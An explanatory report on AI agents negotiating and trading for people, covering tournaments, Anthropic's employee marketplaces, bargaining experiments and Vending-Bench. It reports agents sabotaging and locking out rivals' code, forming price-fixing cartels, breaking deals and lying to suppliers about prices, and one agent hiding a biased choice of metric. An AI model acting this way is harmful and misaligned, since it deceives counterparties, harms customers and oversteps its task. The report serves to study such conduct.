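Warm agents did better overall in every scenario because they reached more deals, although in three of the four scenarios the deals they reached were on worse terms. In the rental scenario, the estimates imply that agents 50 points warmer reached about 12 more deals per 100 negotiations. A typical rental deal gave each side about 2,700 points, about 2,200 more than an impasse. Averaged over all of a warmer agent's negotiations, the extra deals added about 260 points per negotiation and the worse terms subtracted about 60.

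Whether warmth benefits the principal therefore depends on how an impasse is scored. Suppose the principal had another tenant waiting on terms worth 2,200 points. Each extra deal would then gain only about 500 points, and the advantage of warmth would disappear. This is a rough calculation, because agents with such a good alternative would also bargain differently. But a principal with a strong fallback has less to lose from using a cold agent than one who needs the deal.

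Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it. A small supplier bargaining with a large retailer might be in that position.

Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation in points between individual negotiations. Luck and the opponent matter much more, but their effects largely average out over hundreds of negotiations, so the two traits are substantially linked to an agent's average score. The 226 points in the rental scenario are slightly more than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores, which is 208.

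In the transcripts, warm agents expressed more gratitude, wrote longer messages and asked more questions. A 50-point difference in warmth went with about one extra question in every five messages. In a contract with several issues, questions could help an agent learn what the other side wants and so reach a deal, even if politeness itself had no effect.

### A warm agent helps the other side more

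Vaccaro and colleagues also ran the analysis with the opponent's warmth included. In the rental scenario, an agent scored about 228 points more when its own prompt was 50 points warmer, and about 325 more when its opponent's prompt was 50 points warmer. The opponent's warmth also mattered more than the agent's own in the other three scenarios.

Whether warmth helps therefore depends on the objective. It raises an agent's own score, and it raises the sum of the scores even more. But it lowers the agent's relative score, because the other side gains more. A principal who only wanted to beat the counterpart should prefer a cold agent, even though it would make fewer deals and earn fewer points.

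Counterparts also gave warmer agents better ratings. After each negotiation, the opposing agent completed a questionnaire on the fairness of the process, its satisfaction with the result and its feelings about the relationship. Agents that were 50 points warmer were rated up to half a point higher, but most of that difference reflects whether the two sides reached a deal. Closed deals got an average rating of about 5.6 or 5.7 almost regardless of who was on the other side. Within closed deals, the same 50 points raised the rating by 0.02 at most, so any goodwill a warm agent earned beyond the deal itself was too small to detect with this questionnaire.

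A language model's satisfaction ratings may also differ from a person's. In the study, ratings that people gave after their own negotiations had a correlation of 0.58 with ratings that a model gave after reading the same transcripts. This suggests that people and models react to similar things, but their ratings still differ considerably.

In this competition, coldness did more damage than dominance. Dominant prompts, which told agents to press their own interests, had no clear link to the number of deals closed in any scenario, and they were associated with better terms in the chair and employment scenarios. The only warning sign was in the table scenario, where a dominant counterpart was associated with fewer deals in the analysis that included the counterpart's traits.

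Of the two prompts described at the start, the ruthless "The Art of the Deal" drove away so many counterparts that, MIT Sloan reports, it struggled to claim any value. "Therapist 2.0", equally selfish but friendly, reached deals and claimed value. "Inject+Voss", the agent with the fake system message, was among the best at claiming value, but it was among the 12% of agents that counterparts rated lowest.

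Walsh reports that many entrants assumed a ruthless agent would do best. The 157 people who competed in both rounds saw how their agents compared with others after the first, and on average they made their prompts colder and more dominant for the second. People who had faced a tough agent in the 2018 experiment also wrote harsher instructions afterward. If warmth itself helps agents close deals, the changes removed some of what had made these entrants' agents successful.

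### Hostile and desperate personas

An earlier paper, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. It introduced NegotiationArena, a set of games in which language models divided a sum of money, traded resources or haggled over a price. The researchers gave one model a persona and had it negotiate against a model without one. An agent that pretended to be desolate and desperate improved its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4. A hostile persona also raised payoffs in some of the games.

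The desperate persona is weak evidence that harshness pays, because pleading is neither cold nor forceful. Like hostility, it puts emotional pressure on a counterpart to concede, but if it works, it does so by making the other side sympathetic. The hostile persona is the real challenge to the MIT result.

The difference is probably due to the opponents. The GPT-4 opponent in 2024 had no bargaining instructions beyond the rules of the game. It may have been as prone to closing a deal as the untrained buyers that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, and therefore likely to placate an angry counterpart. Insulting such an opponent carries little risk. In the MIT competition, the opponents followed prompts that people had written to win, and many of them walked away.

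The games also differed. When the parties are only dividing a fixed sum, the agent gains whatever the other side gives up and has little to learn from listening. In the MIT contract scenarios, agents gained by finding out what the counterpart cared about. But the difference in games cannot be the whole explanation, because warm agents also did better in the MIT price negotiations.

Whether harshness appears to pay also depends on how a study treats failed negotiations. If the MIT researchers had looked only at closed deals, they would have concluded that warmth costs an agent money, and harshness would have looked like good advice. Any study that leaves out impasses, or whose agents rarely reach one, measures the part of bargaining where cold agents do best.

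An agent can also do well when its offers are often rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents earned the most, using aggressive offers that the others often turned down. An agent can recover from many refusals if the game continues after each one, but an agent in the MIT competition lost the whole deal when its counterpart left.

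### Is it the warmth that closes the deals?

The MIT result is a correlation across prompts that different people wrote. Every agent in the tournament faced the same opponents, but warm and cold prompts could still differ in other ways. For example, people who know more about negotiation may write prompts that are warmer and also contain better advice about making trades. The main analysis adjusted only for dominance.

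The researchers' setup could have made this worse. They began each system prompt with "Pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" so that the agents would rely on their entrants' advice. This worked well for linking results to prompts, but an agent with a short, aggressive prompt might have done badly because it had been told to ignore what it had learned about negotiation and given nothing useful to replace it.

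The prompt for the overall winner, "NegoMate", instructed the agent to reason step by step about its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this reasoning hidden. An agent using this approach earned the most points in the contract scenarios and received the second-highest ratings from counterparts. Careful preparation could produce both results however warm or harsh the agent is.

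NegotiationArena isolates the effect of an instruction better, because it added a persona to an otherwise identical agent. But it tested those personas against a narrow set of opponents, which are now several generations old. The MIT competition's GPT-4o-mini is old too. A convincing test would take a few dozen varied prompts, add or remove one sentence about manner in each, and run both versions against the full range of opponents with current models. In a marketplace that Anthropic ran for its own employees, aggressive instructions made no detectable difference.

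The 2018 experiment did vary harshness under controlled conditions, though its scripted agents negotiated with people. Mell and colleagues assigned toughness and rudeness separately to measure the effect of each. Tough agents averaged 36.6 points and fair ones 32.1, while people averaged 24.7 against tough agents and 30.1 against fair ones. Toughness mostly moved points from the person to the agent and barely changed the total. Rudeness had no effect on either side's points.

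Those tough agents had a safeguard that a prompt like "The Art of the Deal" lacks. They conceded when the person kept pushing, and if time was running out without a deal, they made a last offer that slightly favoured the person. This let them demand nearly everything at the start with little risk of ending with nothing. A principal who wants a hard bargainer could copy this without making the agent unpleasant, by instructing it to open high, concede on a schedule and make an acceptable offer before the deadline.

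## Anthropic's employee marketplaces: instructions compared with model strength

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had agents trade real belongings on behalf of its employees, whereas the agents in the MIT competition negotiated over imaginary furniture. Anthropic compared the effects of people's instructions and of using a stronger model. The stronger model got better prices, while aggressive instructions made no detectable difference. If that held generally, a principal would do better to pay for a good model than to focus on its instructions.

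### A classified market with no people in it

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack, and could not ask the people they represented any questions.

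Participants asked for very different negotiating styles. One said it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", because the other traders were coworkers. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent spoke in a drawl and described shedding a tear while haggling over a folding bike.

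Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the results of all four markets before learning which one was real.

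### What a stronger model was worth

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how each choice affected a participant's results. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
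| Price received as seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The Opus price estimates come from comparing sales of the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. The median sale price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, in markets where participants averaged between five and six deals.

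Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets, so the results are good evidence that model strength matters. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because Anthropic did not randomly assign who traded with whom. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

If a Haiku seller and a Haiku buyer both switch to Opus, their price gains nearly cancel. The estimates imply that the seller's switch raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. Each principal has a reason to buy a stronger agent, but if both do, they pay for better models and trade at almost the same price as before. The two owners who each hired an aggressive sales manager were in a similar position, except that their customers gained from the managers' rivalry, while here the main beneficiary would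 be whoever sells the models.

The deal totals show little sign that stronger agents help everyone by finding trades that weaker ones miss. The real market, where every agent used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. Some of the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may therefore have come at the expense of Haiku users.

### People with the weaker agent did not notice

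Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

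That last comparison included too few people to show that they were indifferent. Even if seven in ten people preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would produce a significant difference only about half the time. An average near 4 could also come from unfair deals that favoured opposite sides. But the survey gives no sign that people noticed a disadvantage that was clear in the prices.

People represented by the weaker model had little chance of noticing their disadvantage because, as *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out, they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. The bike's owner would have needed to see both sales to know that Haiku had sold it for $27 less. A company with thousands of negotiations can measure the difference by assigning two models at random and comparing the results, as Anthropic did, but someone who sells a bike once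 a decade has too few sales to compare.

Customers who can't see that an agent serves them badly have no reason to replace it, so unequal agents are harder to correct than most inferior products. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists worsening inequality among the main risks of markets where agents trade with each other. Project Deal shows one way this could happen without deception or a ruthless objective. If richer people can afford stronger agents, they will get slightly better terms in many transactions, and the people on the other side will consider each one fair.

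### Why the result on instructions is weaker

The evidence on aggressive instructions is much less precise than the evidence on models. Participants chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets. Anthropic could therefore compare the same person's results under two models, but had to compare people who gave aggressive instructions with people who didn't. Those groups may also have differed in what they owned, what they wanted and how they set prices.

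Aggression may still have had a sizable effect on what buyers paid, even though the effect was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that aggressive buyers could have paid from about $3 less to about $4.50 more than others. That range includes a saving as large as the one from Opus. The estimated effect of aggression on the chance of a sale (5.2 points) is also not much smaller than that of Opus (6.6 points), and neither is significant.

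Asking prices complicate the comparison further. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found a difference of only about $1. (A footnote describes the outcome in this regression as the fraction of the gap between asking and minimum price that the agent captured, but gives the result in dollars, so the figure is hard to interpret.)

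Adjusting for asking prices is right if the aim is to isolate the effect of a tough manner. But an asking price is also an instruction, and a principal can change it. Some of the $6 may have come from telling the agent to ask for more, and some from owning more valuable things. An experiment could separate the two by giving randomly chosen sellers a higher asking price for the same item.

### Trading books with an incomplete idea of the reader

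Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and traded on an open floor. The aim was to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, 201 people took part.

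Anthropic also tested preference elicitation, which means finding out what a principal wants. Participants ranked ten books, and the company compared each person's ranking with the one their agent had inferred from the chat. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books.

Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent got about 27 right and nearly four in ten wrong. Random guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, and people may find it hard to rank books they have never read.

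Suppose an agent makes 100 swaps, each for a book it believes its principal will like more. If it is right 61% of the time, the principal gets a better-liked book in 61 swaps and a less-liked one in 39, a net gain of 22 instead of 100. This probably exaggerates the problem, since agents should be more reliable about books they rank far apart. But haggling more skilfully would not prevent the bad swaps, and would make the agent better at obtaining books its principal likes less.

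Anthropic largely explains the market's shortcomings the same way. The agents traded well but knew too little about the people they represented. In Project Deal, one agent had judged its principal's taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Letting agents ask their users questions during a negotiation would help, but each question takes some of the time that delegation is meant to save. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about standards for how its agents negotiate, including when an agent should check with its user partway through.

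Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The researchers set the instructions themselves, which removes the main weakness of Project Deal's comparison. According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone left with a book. A ruthless agent scored only 0.02 points more than a cooperative one, while an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 points more than one running on Haiku.

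Those scores measure how well an agent did by the ranking that Claude inferred for its principal. Given how often the inferred and actual rankings disagreed, the reader probably gained less than 0.12 from using Opus.

### Did the agents have different objectives?

Most of the instructions in Project Deal changed the agents' manner. Lowballing and playing a sad cowboy are both ways of pursuing a good price. Anthropic cites the cowboy example as evidence that its agents followed instructions well, so poor compliance should not explain the null result. The example shows that Claude can keep up a style, but an agent can do that without changing the offers it makes or the prices it accepts.

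Instructions about the goal visibly changed what the agents did. One participant let her agent buy itself a gift for under $5, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. An agent told to get her the best value would not have bought them. In Project Swap, the cooperative agents, which had an added aim, accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

On average, that added aim left their principals only slightly worse off. It may have helped the group if a small sacrifice by one agent let someone else go home with a book, but comparing the agents' own scores cannot show this. The comparison also doesn't test a relative objective, which looked most dangerous in theory. An agent with that objective would have gained from leaving the other side with a bad book, whereas a ruthless agent in Project Swap tried to get a good book for its principal.

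The setting also gave aggressive bargaining little chance to affect the results. The traders were volunteers and colleagues who would exchange their goods in person, and most items were cheap. An agent that received an insulting offer could look for another partner among dozens. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that companies may give agents very different incentives.

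Whether the model matters more than the instructions depends on which models and which instructions the experimenter compares. Anthropic compared its largest and smallest current models. The model effect would probably have been smaller with two models closer in size, and the instruction effect would have been very large if one agent had an ordinary instruction and the other was told never to sell below twice the market price.

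A more specific goal can also greatly improve an agent's choices. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* covers an unreviewed working paper in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma had eight language models choose between coffee products. When looking up product details was free, the models found the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions with a vague goal and 94% with a specific one. When each lookup carried a simulated cost of $10, the figures were 29% and 83%. The vague wording did little harm until the models had to decide which facts were worth paying for. They had no counterpart to bargain with, but a negotiating agent faces a similar choice when it decides what to ask.

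Differences between principals can also persist when agents negotiate for them. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its prompts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the agents' results in that study reflected and amplified the differences between those people. Anthropic describes its own finding as somewhat in tension with that of Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

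A likely reason for the difference is who wrote the prompts. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in a similar way, and Anthropic produced the prompts from their answers. This process may have filled in details that less skilled principals would have left out. If so, a standard interview could reduce one source of inequality, though people would still differ in which model they could afford.

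### A correct objective and a losing contract

Liang and Xu gave agents exact payoff formulas, so the agents didn't have to find out what their principals wanted. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and compared the agents' bargaining to that of perfectly rational players.

In their game, a seller makes a product at a cost of 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it at 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The payoffs are

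buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

If demand averages 80 and they agree on 80 units for 3,480, expected sales are about 76 units, because demand sometimes falls short of the order. Each side then makes about 1,080. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing. Each round of delay multiplies a side's profit by its discount factor, a number below 1 that represents its patience. A deal in the third round is worth 81% of its first-round value to a side with a factor of 0.9, and 16% to a side with a factor of 0.4.

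Liang and Xu grouped the models into three tiers of strength. The surplus figures are percentages of the largest joint surplus possible.

| | Rounds to agree | Surplus, ignoring delay | Surplus, counting delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
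| Rational play | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | None |

The last column shows the clearest failure. Both agents were told to reject any offer that would lose them money, and their prompts contained everything they needed to spot one. Yet in almost a fifth of the weakest models' negotiations, one side accepted a loss. For example, a buyer whose demand averages 40 units might agree to buy 80 for 3,000. It would sell about 40 for 2,400 and lose 600.

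Rewording the goal is unlikely to fix this, because the goal was already correct. Liang and Xu recommend that ordinary software check the profit on every contract before a weak model can sign it. This makes the reservation value a rule the agent cannot break instead of a sentence in its prompt.

The strongest models avoided losses and found nearly the whole surplus, but they also took the most rounds, so they did no better than the weakest once delay was counted. They had the discount factors and still bargained as if delay mattered little. Liang and Xu treat the figures that include delay as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds and may cost a real company nothing.

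The results also qualify Project Deal's lesson that a stronger model gets better terms, which roughly holds within one developer's range but not across developers. When GPT-5-mini replaced the stronger GPT-5.2 as buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, was among the strongest models and kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

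When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Every developer's models received the same prompts, so they apparently bargained differently despite having the same stated objective. Anthropic tested only its own models, and Liang and Xu did not test Anthropic's, so it is unclear what share buyers would get with Claude.

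### Patience as an objective

Liang and Xu also found that an instruction mattered more than the model. The stated discount factors explained 90% of the systematic variation in the split in their experiment. Model strength, the buyer's level of demand and who proposed first together explained the rest.

A discount factor has this much influence because it changes what the agent gains by refusing an offer. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, where both sides know everything, the first proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by waiting a round. The proposer's own share is then

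(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. A buyer with a factor of 0.4 who proposes first to a seller with 0.9 gets 16% of the surplus. If the buyer's factor were 0.9, it would get 53%.

The principal can choose the discount factor in the prompt, and it need not match the principal's real one. An impatient retailer could tell its agent to bargain as though it were patient, which is a form of strategic delegation that changes a single parameter. In this experiment, the prompts disclosed both discount factors to both agents, whereas a real supplier would have to rely on the retailer's own claim about its discount factor.

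If both sides exaggerate, the split returns to about even and the talks take longer. When both agents had a factor of 0.9, they averaged 3.39 rounds, more than under any other combination, and reached slightly fewer deals. The extra rounds take only seconds when two programs exchange offers, but much longer if a person has to approve each one. Liang and Xu also found that the best setting depends on the agent's role and model, so a principal cannot assume that telling its agent to be more patient will always help.

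## Sabotage and price-fixing among agents given single goals

The buyers and sellers in Liang and Xu's experiment had formulas that covered everything their principals stood to gain. Most people instead give an agent a job, such as rewriting a program or running a shop, and don't mention anyone else the work will affect. In recent experiments, agents with such jobs sabotaged each other when their jobs clashed, but often cooperated at their customers' expense when they were sellers in the same market.

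### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could reach a fourth machine that held a backend, the part of a program that runs on a server. Anthropic asked each copy to rewrite this backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

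The three jobs were incompatible because an agent that put its own version into service displaced another agent's. An agent that had just installed the Rust version might return to find a TypeScript version running instead, with nothing on the machine to explain that another user had asked for it. All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine, and disguised their own software so that the others would leave it alone. The attacks became more aggressive as the runs went on.

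None of these agents had a relative objective. The Rust agent gained nothing from the TypeScript agent's failure itself, but stopping the TypeScript agent was one way to finish its own job. A selfish goal can produce the same hostility as a goal of beating the other side. But a selfish agent has no reason to keep fighting once it sees that there is an easier way to get what it wants or that fighting won't work. An agent built on the newer model Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, noted that this could harm real colleagues, and weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

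Agents with single goals can also harm each other without hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that tried for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the codebase runs into four kinds by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up. Some ended in a truce that all three accepted, and the rest never settled.

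How the runs ended depended heavily on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%).

In the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not acting out of malice. They left apologies in the code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. The coin-collecting agents made a similar mistake when they took a partner's idea of fairness for cheating, but a language model can write a note asking the other agent what it is trying to do.

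The 98% figure describes how the runs ended, and the agents often behaved worse before that. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. A user whose agent was locked out for an hour might not consider such a run a success. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force faster.

All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, so Mythos 5 agents only had to reach a truce with each other. A truce needs everyone's agreement, and an Opus 4.6 agent that keeps fighting could exploit a Mythos 5 agent that stands down. The peaceful GPT-4 players in Welfare Diplomacy did badly against a single exploiter for much the same reason. Runs with mixed models would show how much the 98% figure depends on all the agents being the same model.

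### Does a truce serve the principals?

No truce could give all three users what they asked for. If the agents stop and call for a human, nobody's job gets done during the run, but the users learn about the conflict and can settle it themselves. Most of them would probably want that, especially if they work for the same company.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter without asking, by agreeing to hold a tournament that measured how well the application performed in each language and to adopt the winner. In the run Anthropic describes, Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned the jobs their users had given them.

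A tournament is still better than a fight. Suppose each user values their own language at 9 points and the old backend at 0. If each of the three agents is equally likely to win, a tournament is worth 3 points to each user on average, and a fight is worth 3 points minus whatever damage it does. All three users would therefore choose the tournament in advance, even though two of them will end up with nothing.

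But this tournament wasn't evenly matched. The Rust agent proposed it expecting Rust to win, and looked for measures that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to look as if it was shopping for a favourable metric. The other two agents agreed to a contest that their principals were likely to lose. The Rust agent served its principal in a familiar way, by defending a selfish demand with a principle that sounds fair.

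The users whose agents lost may not have minded. Someone who asks for TypeScript might mainly want to get away from Python and be nearly as happy with Rust. Someone else might need TypeScript because nobody on their team knows anything else. The agents could not tell these cases apart with a speed test; they had to ask. An instruction such as "if you find someone else changing the same system, stop and tell me" would have helped all three users, whatever they wanted. But Anthropic's published results compare models, so they do not show how much such an instruction would help.

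### Vending machines on the same street

Sellers in the same market also have conflicting interests, since each wants the others' customers, but they share an interest in a high price.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a language model can manage a business. The model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Under the single-player prompt, the model's primary goal is to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of ...", and it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" when the year ends. Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, puts several machines at the same location and lets the agents collaborate and trade, but still scores each agent individually.

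This goal gives customers, suppliers and rivals no value of their own. They matter only as far as they affect the balance.

In July 2026, the competitors were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

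Agreeing on a higher price raises the profit on each bottle, which gives the machines a reason to agree and also a reason to undercut each other. Suppose each machine sells 20 bottles a day at $2.15. It makes 65 cents on each bottle, or $13 a day. If one machine drops its price to $2.14 and attracts all 60 buyers, it makes 64 cents on each bottle, or $38.40 a day, while the others earn nothing.

The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus cut its price to $2.14 the next day, and Sol then demanded that the simulated management fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. At that point, the collapse of the agreement had saved customers one cent a bottle. A real price war would have brought the price much closer to $1.50.

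Opus 5 did more than fix prices. According to Inc. Russia, it also tried to divide the market by product, and sold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It threatened a price war against those that refused. It broke 11 of its agreements with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Its goal gave it reasons both to make agreements and to break them, but no reason to be honest about either.

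### The same goal with different models

Andon Labs has run Arena with successive groups of models, and the amount of collusion has varied greatly.

| Games in 2026 | Competitors | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started all of them, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three took part, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
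| Reported in September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also colluded. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes it forming a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than its predecessors had.

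The goal seems to have stayed roughly the same, so the differences probably come mostly from the models. An instruction to maximise the bank balance does not specify whether price-fixing is acceptable, so each model's behaviour depends on its training. A principal who upgrades to a new model may therefore get a different policy on price-fixing with the same prompt.

These samples are small, with only five Arena games behind the June comparison, and the competitors changed each time. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) points out that Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that dealt with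 coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference.

Collusion didn't reliably make money. Fable 5 finished last in the June games, behind GPT-5.5, which never colluded. Fable 5 may simply have been worse at running the business, but the principal of an agent like this would still have taken on the legal risk of a cartel and finished last.

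Fable 5's reasoning also suggests that a model may know the relevant rule and still not follow it. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". The models knew they were in a simulation, and some of them may have reasoned that no real customer would suffer. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs treats the games more as a source of observations than as a firm basis for ranking models. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that the results still matter because nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish a game from real life.

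A model that refuses to collude may still use deception to increase its profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But in a solo run, when it was paying $1.35 for a soda and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the agent's pursuit of its single goal harmed a supplier instead of customers. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four September games, also lied to suppliers and kept goods they had forgotten to charge for.

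### Collusion without an agreement

Anthropic found similar behaviour in a simpler market. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price of 10 and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. The game was a version of Bertrand competition. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price falls to their cost.

When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports the same pattern in a simulated eight-round auction. Every model tested used the chat channel to form a cartel, although no prompt suggested it.

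Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. This is harder to prevent than a conspiracy because the agents exchange no offers or promises. A company could forbid its agent to discuss prices with competitors, and the agent could obey while still keeping its price high. This may be especially easy for copies of the same model. Anthropic observed in several experiments that copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so an agent that holds its price can expect its rivals to do the same.

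The wording of a prompt can also raise prices without mentioning an agreement between competitors. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The agents saw past prices and profits but couldn't communicate. The researchers compared two prompts that both told the agent to put its user's long-run profit first and to explore different strategies. One warned the agent against doing anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged bolder experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

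Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the warning about profitability led to higher prices than the reminder about undercutting, seemingly in part because agents given the warning put more weight on avoiding a price war. GPT-4 is old by now, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. But the finding fits the delegation theory of Fershtman, Judd and Sklivas, in which owners competing on price do better with mild managers. Those owners chose mild managers deliberately, though, whereas someone could write the warning about profitability without considering its effect on rivals.

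This makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to avoid unprofitable moves has given sensible advice, and an inspector who reads the prompt will find nothing wrong with it. If competing shopkeepers give the same advice, or buy the same software with the advice built in, their customers pay more.

### Bidders told to cooperate

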